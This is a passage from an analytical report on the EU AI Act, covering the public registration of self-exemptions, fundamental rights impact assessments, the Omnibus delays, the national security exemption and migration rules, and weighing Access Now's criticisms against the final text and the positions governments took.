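Under Access Now's proposal of August 2021, all four would have had to do an assessment, though usually only a DPIA, and the public could have looked up all four uses. The final law requires a FRIA from three of them and lets the public look up only one use. The employer will still normally need a DPIA, and it must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. Applicants will therefore know about the system, but a journalist or trade union cannot use the database to find every employer that relies on it.

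### The dispute over self-exemptions

The database is also meant to list the systems that providers have exempted under Article 6(3). In its AI Omnibus proposal, the Commission wanted to abolish the duty in Article 49(2) to register these exemptions. Its staff estimated that registration took a company an average of at most two and a half hours, and that ending it would save each company 100 euros.

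Access Now organised a joint letter against the plan, which 52 organisations and eight individuals signed. Access Now's *A call to EU legislators* raises three objections:

- authorities would not know how many providers had exempted themselves, or notice that one country had 3,000 exemptions and another only six;
- providers would have an incentive to opt out unseen, and could undercut competitors that followed the rules;
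- the public would not know which systems were exempt, so the people affected could not challenge an exemption.

The Commission's plan would still have required providers to document their reasons and show them to an authority on request. But as EDRi and its co-authors noted, an authority may not know whom to ask if nobody has to register. Not having to register would also save companies little, only a million euros in total even if 10,000 of them exempted themselves. The signatories exaggerated, though, when they wrote that registration "ensures" that providers cannot circumvent the Act. A dishonest provider can simply not register, or claim that its product does not match any use in Annex III. Registration mainly exposes doubtful exemptions that providers openly claim.

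Parliament and the Council both rejected the Commission's plan but agreed to shorten the entries. Before the trilogue, Access Now and 39 other organisations objected to the shorter entries as well. They pointed out in a letter, available as Amnesty International's *Open Letter*, that providers already have the information and that omitting it would make oversight harder.

The final text nevertheless deleted two items from the public entry: the summary of the provider's reasons and the list of countries where the system is on sale. In the amending law, the European Union justified the deletions as making the duty more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That reasoning assumes the provider has classified its system correctly, which registration is supposed to help others check.

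The provider must still state which of the four conditions in Article 6(3) it relies on. For instance, a researcher will be able to see that a company regards its recruitment software as preparatory, but not why. The lack of a list of countries will also make it difficult to draw the comparison in Access Now's first objection. The campaign did secure the most important point, that exemptions remain visible.

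### What happened to FRIAs

The Omnibus kept FRIAs despite pressure from industry to weaken or remove them. Article 27 used to say that a FRIA "shall complement" an existing DPIA. Under the new wording, a deployer whose DPIA already meets a FRIA requirement may refer to the relevant section or copy it into the FRIA.

EDRi, Access Now and their co-authors did not object to avoiding duplicate work, but they feared that deployers would claim that a DPIA covered everything and never do a proper FRIA. The text does not permit this, because a deployer may rely on the DPIA only for the requirements it meets. Whether deployers respect that limit will depend partly on the AI Office's template, since this is the form that authorities will receive. The Commission has published a draft and asked for comments (European Commission, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights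 impact assessment*). *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) is a separate guide to the method for EU-funded researchers and has no official force.

### The vote and the delay

The Omnibus was meant to do more than trim the database. Technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up their supervisory authorities, so companies faced higher costs than legislators had expected. The EU concluded that it had to postpone the high-risk rules and simplify some of them. Access Now and its allies replied that the Commission should have dealt with the delays by issuing guidance and giving authorities more resources. They also criticised the Commission for relying on discussions with industry and for not producing a proper impact assessment of its proposal.

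In June 2026 they urged Parliament to reject the whole package, including the parts they had improved. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). Raposo objected for the opposite reason, calling the changes more cosmetic than real and arguing that the EU had only bought itself time.

The amending law, now in force, postponed the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to 2 December 2027. The postponement does not mention Article 49, so formally the duty to register already applies. In practice, providers have nothing to register until that date, because the rules that define high-risk systems and allow self-exemptions do not apply before then.

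Many systems will remain exempt after the deadline, because the high-risk rules do not cover a system that was on the market before then unless its design changes significantly. This exception extends to later copies of the same model. A bank could therefore install credit-scoring software in 2029 without doing a FRIA, as long as the provider first sold that model before December 2027 and has not significantly changed it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

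## The national security exemption and the verdict on the final law

Article 2(3) exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes from the whole Act, including its bans. The police are exempt from only some of the Act's rules, whereas an intelligence agency that uses the same software to look for spies need not follow any of them.

### What counts as national security

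The EU's legislators considered international law, which already governs the use of lethal force, a better framework for military AI than the Act. The scope of national security is less clear because EU legislation does not define it. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice described it as a state's interest in protecting its essential functions, which includes preventing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country. Ordinary policing, even of serious crime, is a matter of public security, and the Act applies to it.

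In Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024), the legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou explains that the Court separates the two by treating a threat to national security as grave and specific, and crime and unrest as a general and permanent risk. Vogiatzoglou doubts that this distinction works for AI products, because nobody can apply it to future threats when a product is sold. Intelligence agencies and police forces also increasingly work together, which makes the distinction even harder to draw.

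### How the exemption grew

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI for military purposes, so Access Now's submission that August does not discuss national security. In November the Slovenian government, which then chaired the Council, circulated a draft that also excluded national security. On 18 November 2022 the governments' ambassadors approved the exemption as part of the Council's position, which ministers adopted on 6 December. Several governments had wanted the exemption, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*.

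Parliament's position had no national security exemption, but the final law does. It applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so a private contractor working for an intelligence agency is also exempt. It also covers foreign systems that nobody sells in the EU, if people in the EU use their output exclusively for national security purposes.

The final exemption is narrower in one respect than the one in the Slovenian draft, which covered systems "developed or used" exclusively for national security. The Act exempts a system only to the extent that someone sells or uses it for that purpose, so designing a product for intelligence agencies does not make it permanently exempt.

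### The coalition's counter-proposal

The coalition's alternative dates from March 2022. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) drafted it, and Access Now and six other organisations endorsed it. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) proposed two changes to Article 2(3):

- **Military uses.** The exemption would cover only operations with military or defence implications that armed forces carry out under the EU's common foreign and security policy. The EU treaties do not define "military purposes", and ECNL asked whether the term would include facial recognition on a peacekeeping or humanitarian mission.
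- **National security.** There would be no blanket exemption. Any exemption for systems that governments use exclusively for national security would leave EU law in force wherever it already applied to the activity.

ECNL argued that nobody can tell in advance which technology will serve only national security, since developers don't build one system for investigating drug gangs and another for bomb threats. Its example was Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group and nominally a national security tool. Governments also used it for law enforcement, and some used it to spy on ministers, journalists and protesters, as ECNL wrote in EDRi's *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022).

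ECNL also pointed out that the Act regulates products, not security policy. Its requirements mostly ensure that a system is accurate, robust and secure, and a counter-terrorism agency needs those qualities at least as much as a bank does.

ECNL wanted every exemption to pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality, but the article proposed in the amendment contained no such test and did not name anyone to apply it. By July 2023, in the joint text that AlgorithmWatch and Amnesty International attached to their letter, the coalition simply wanted the exemption rejected.

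### Whether the treaties allow it

In its statement on the final law, Access Now claimed that the exemption goes "beyond what is allowed for in the EU treaties". Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council's case for the exemption, in recital 24 of the Act, rests on that article and on the operational needs of security agencies, which have their own national rules. An agency that had to disclose its tools to a product regulator might well reveal what it could detect. But the Act already has a closed register for the police, and legislators could have extended it to security agencies instead of exempting them.

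The Court of Justice has read Article 4(2) more narrowly than many governments would like. In *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, both decided on 6 October 2020, it ruled on national laws that made telecoms companies store their customers' traffic and location data or hand it over to the state. According to the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020), governments may not demand this data indiscriminately, even to safeguard national security. The Court held that invoking national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" by itself. But it allowed a state to order such storage for a limited period if the state faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable.

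European Law Blog's *Bulk data interception/retention judgments of the CJEU* (2020) notes that, after the rulings, the treaty still exempts the activities of intelligence agencies, though narrowly. Vogiatzoglou reads the exemption as holding only while the state acts alone, with EU law applying once a government imposes duties on a private company. The Act exempts private companies too, so Vogiatzoglou concludes that it "arguably" contradicts the Court.

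That "arguably" matters because the Court was interpreting existing laws on telecoms data and did not rule that every EU law must reach as far into national security as the treaties permit. The EU can usually choose to regulate less than the treaties allow. Prabu and Wisniak, two ECNL staff members, themselves list the rulings' application to AI as an open question in *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability* (2026). Access Now would have had a stronger case if it had claimed that the treaties did not require so wide an exemption. That claim would still have undercut the Council, which presented the exemption as following from Article 4(2).

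The exemption, in Article 2(3), has not changed since. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended two other paragraphs of Article 2 and added one. National governments can still adopt stricter safeguards of their own, as the Slovenian group Danes je nov dan called on its government to do in EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025).

### Facial recognition at a protest

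Suppose an intelligence agency buys a live facial recognition system for counter-terrorism, and the police later want to use it at a protest. The table is based on recital 24 and the rules on live identification.

| Situation | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The agency uses the system only to look for terrorists | No, and the company that sold it for this purpose is exempt too |
| The police borrow it to identify demonstrators who broke shop windows | Yes, even if they borrow it for one day; live identification for this purpose is illegal |
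| The police use it to prevent a terrorist attack on the protest | Yes, if this is policing: they need authorisation from a court or independent authority. No, if it is exclusively a matter of national security |
| The company sells the system to both the agency and the police | Yes for the company and the police, but not for the agency's own use |

The third case is the difficult one because the Act's exception for preventing terrorist attacks treats counter-terrorism as police work, while the Court names terrorism as the typical threat to national security. A government can therefore describe the same operation as police work or as national security, and it must ask for permission under the Act only if it calls the operation police work. In an urgent case, the police may start without permission, but they must request it within 24 hours and delete the results if it is refused.

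However, a government cannot lawfully treat just any protest as a national security matter. The journalists Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) wrote in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* that the police could now "freely" target climate demonstrations if they had national security concerns. That is too strong, because the purpose must be exclusively national security and the Court's definition sets a high bar. But a government's use of the exemption is hard to check. The Act does not require the government to tell anyone that it is relying on the exemption, so a regulator may never find out.

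Governments have stretched the meaning of "national security" before. Prabu and Wisniak describe how Spain cited it in 2018 when refusing to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills. Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument only in 2025. Hungary has banned Pride events and used facial recognition against people who took part. It had not invoked the exemption by February 2026, but Prabu and Wisniak fear it easily could.

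Other laws still apply to exempt systems. The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exception for national security, and EU data protection law covers data that an agency obtains from private companies. For this reason the Dutch lawyer Anton Ekker told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that oversight under these laws usually begins only after someone's rights have been violated. Vogiatzoglou suspects that the exemption will rarely be used, because a company that sells to both police and intelligence agencies would gain little from building a second, non-compliant version. That may protect people from badly made systems, but it does not limit how an agency uses a system that works well.

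### The statement of 13 March 2024

On the day Parliament approved the Act, Access Now published its verdict under the title "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement". Access Now's *The EU AI Act* (2024) called the law "an unambitious piece of product safety legislation" and made five findings:

1. The Act does not properly ban some of the most dangerous uses of AI, including biometric mass surveillance and predictive policing.
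2. Article 6(3) lets developers exempt themselves from the duties for high-risk systems.
3. Police and migration authorities can keep their use of high-risk AI secret from the public.
4. The national security exemption goes further than the treaties allow, and lets governments exempt themselves.
5. The Act creates a separate regime for migrants, refugees and undocumented people, who have far fewer rights than EU citizens and almost no access to a remedy.

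Access Now blamed "outrageous lobbying by industry and law enforcement agencies". It said that Parliament had entered the last trilogue with "a very strong text" and that negotiators then watered it down. Even so, it promised to work with other groups for the strongest possible implementation of the Act and of "the few rights-protecting tools it includes", and to keep exposing abuses.

The account of the last trilogue fits the national security exemption and the bans on facial and emotion recognition, where Parliament had wanted stricter rules. It does not fit the self-exemption, because Parliament had voted for its own version. It also does not fit the fifth finding. In June 2023, Access Now welcomed Parliament's text as "much-improved", but noted in the press release's headline that the ban on dangerous AI surveillance did not cover migrants at the borders.

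### The separate rules for migrants

Access Now based its fifth finding on the work of #ProtectNotSurveil, a coalition it co-leads, which formed in February 2023 to campaign on AI and migration. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent* (2024) objects that the Act:

- does not ban emotion recognition, such as AI "lie detectors", at borders;
- does not ban discriminatory risk assessments of migrants, or forecasts that help authorities push people back across a border;
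- leaves fingerprint scanners and tools that forecast migration off the high-risk list;
- gives the EU's large migration databases until 2030 to comply;
- lets European companies export systems that are illegal in the EU.

The databases include Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints, and ETIAS, the system for authorising visa-free travel. Legislators said the long deadline was needed to avoid disruption. The people whose data these systems process will wait years longer for protection than groups such as job applicants.

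Another gap is in the Act's recitals, which explain how to read its articles. The ban on live facial recognition covers "publicly accessible" spaces, and recital 19 excludes border control areas from these. The ban can therefore apply in an airport's shopping area but not at its passport control.

Access Now's finding is better supported on secrecy than on rights. The Act gives people the same rights regardless of nationality. Migrants can complain to a market surveillance authority, and the ban on social scoring protects them too. Many migration uses, including lie detectors, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. But a complaint requires some evidence, and asylum seekers cannot use the public database to find out which systems the authorities are using on them. They may also fear that complaining will harm their case. "Almost no access to remedy" is therefore a fair description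 of their position in practice.

The coalition's point about forecasting is more debatable. A tool that predicts how many people will arrive on an island does not assess individuals, which is a reason to treat it differently from software that judges asylum claims. A government can use the prediction to prepare beds or to turn boats away. The coalition wanted to ban only uses such as turning boats away, but the Act does not even class the tool as high-risk.

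### The coalition's scorecard

Three weeks after the vote, the wider coalition compared its demands with the Act in AlgorithmWatch's *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024). Leufer and Rodelli were among the publication's eleven contributors. The title is as critical as Access Now's statement, but the comparison is more favourable to the Act.

| Subject | What the coalition counted as a gain | What it found missing |
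|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | High-risk systems must be accessible to disabled people | The same duty for other systems |
| Public database | Public authorities must register their use of high-risk AI | Private deployers, and public entries for police and migration authorities |
| Impact assessments | Fundamental rights impact assessments are in the law | A duty to prevent harm and to consult the people affected |
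| Redress | Rights to complain and to an explanation | A right to representation, and complaints by public interest organisations |
| Bans | Partial bans signal that the EU will draw red lines | Bans without loopholes |
| Environment | Makers of large general-purpose models must document energy use | Rules on water, minerals and other impacts |

The coalition said it had persuaded the EU to adopt the impact assessments and registration by deployers. Its criticism about public interest organisations seems mistaken, because the Act lets organisations as well as individuals file complaints.

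The scorecard's position on national security is more careful than Access Now's statement. The coalition accepted that national security can justify exceptions, but wanted each one assessed against the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. It also worried that countries lack clear procedures for verifying that a threat is real. This objection holds even if the exemption is compatible with the treaties.

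### The defenders of the law

Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who negotiated for the Council, announced the deal in December 2023 and said it contained "no loopholes" undermining fundamental rights. Access Now replied that she was wrong and that the deal was not yet a finished text. Artigas's claim is hard to defend because providers can exempt their own systems and governments need not report their use of the national security exemption.

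Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, had a better case. They presented the Act as the world's first binding law on AI, and it does contain bans and safeguards that did not exist before. One official in the final talks told Maggiore and colleagues that negotiators began discussing the bans at six in the morning, after negotiating all night, and still secured independent authorisation for the uses concerned.

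The European Parliament passed the final law with 523 votes in favour, 24 more than its own stricter text had received nine months earlier. Members evidently thought the law was worth having, but the vote does not refute Access Now, because they could no longer choose the stricter text.

### Who asked for the weaker rules

In its statement, Access Now blamed industry and law enforcement agencies for the result, but the best evidence points to national governments. Maggiore and colleagues, of the journalism cooperative Investigate Europe, obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of the governments' ambassadors.

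| Subject | Governments on record | What they asked for | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | France, supported by Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria | Keep the exemption | Exemption kept |
| Live facial recognition | France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary | A longer list of crimes for which police may use it | 16 crimes |
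| Borders and prisons | Greece | Exclude them from any ban | Neither counts as a public space |
| Emotion recognition | Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia | Limit the ban | Ban only at work and in education |
| Predictive policing | Spain, Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland | Avoid a complete ban | Partial ban |

France was the most insistent on excluding security and defence from the law. On the day the ambassadors approved the Council's position, France's representative said that they must maintain the exclusion "at all costs". A source in Parliament called the dispute over it "one of the toughest" and added, "we lost it". Several governments had also wanted dozens more crimes on the list for facial recognition, but they did not get them.

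Industry may still have influenced what the governments asked for. In November 2023 the French delegation warned that companies might leave the EU if the rules were too strict, an argument that suits those companies. But the documents record only what ambassadors said, so they don't show who had persuaded them. The #ProtectNotSurveil statement, published at the same time as Access Now's, fits this evidence better than Access Now's does because it named member states alongside the police and the security industry.

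"Lobbying" is also an odd word for what governments do in the Council, which is one half of the EU's legislature and has as much right as Parliament to amend a law. The stronger complaint is about secrecy, because voters in France or Greece could not see what their governments were asking for until journalists published it in January 2025, ten months after Parliament's vote.
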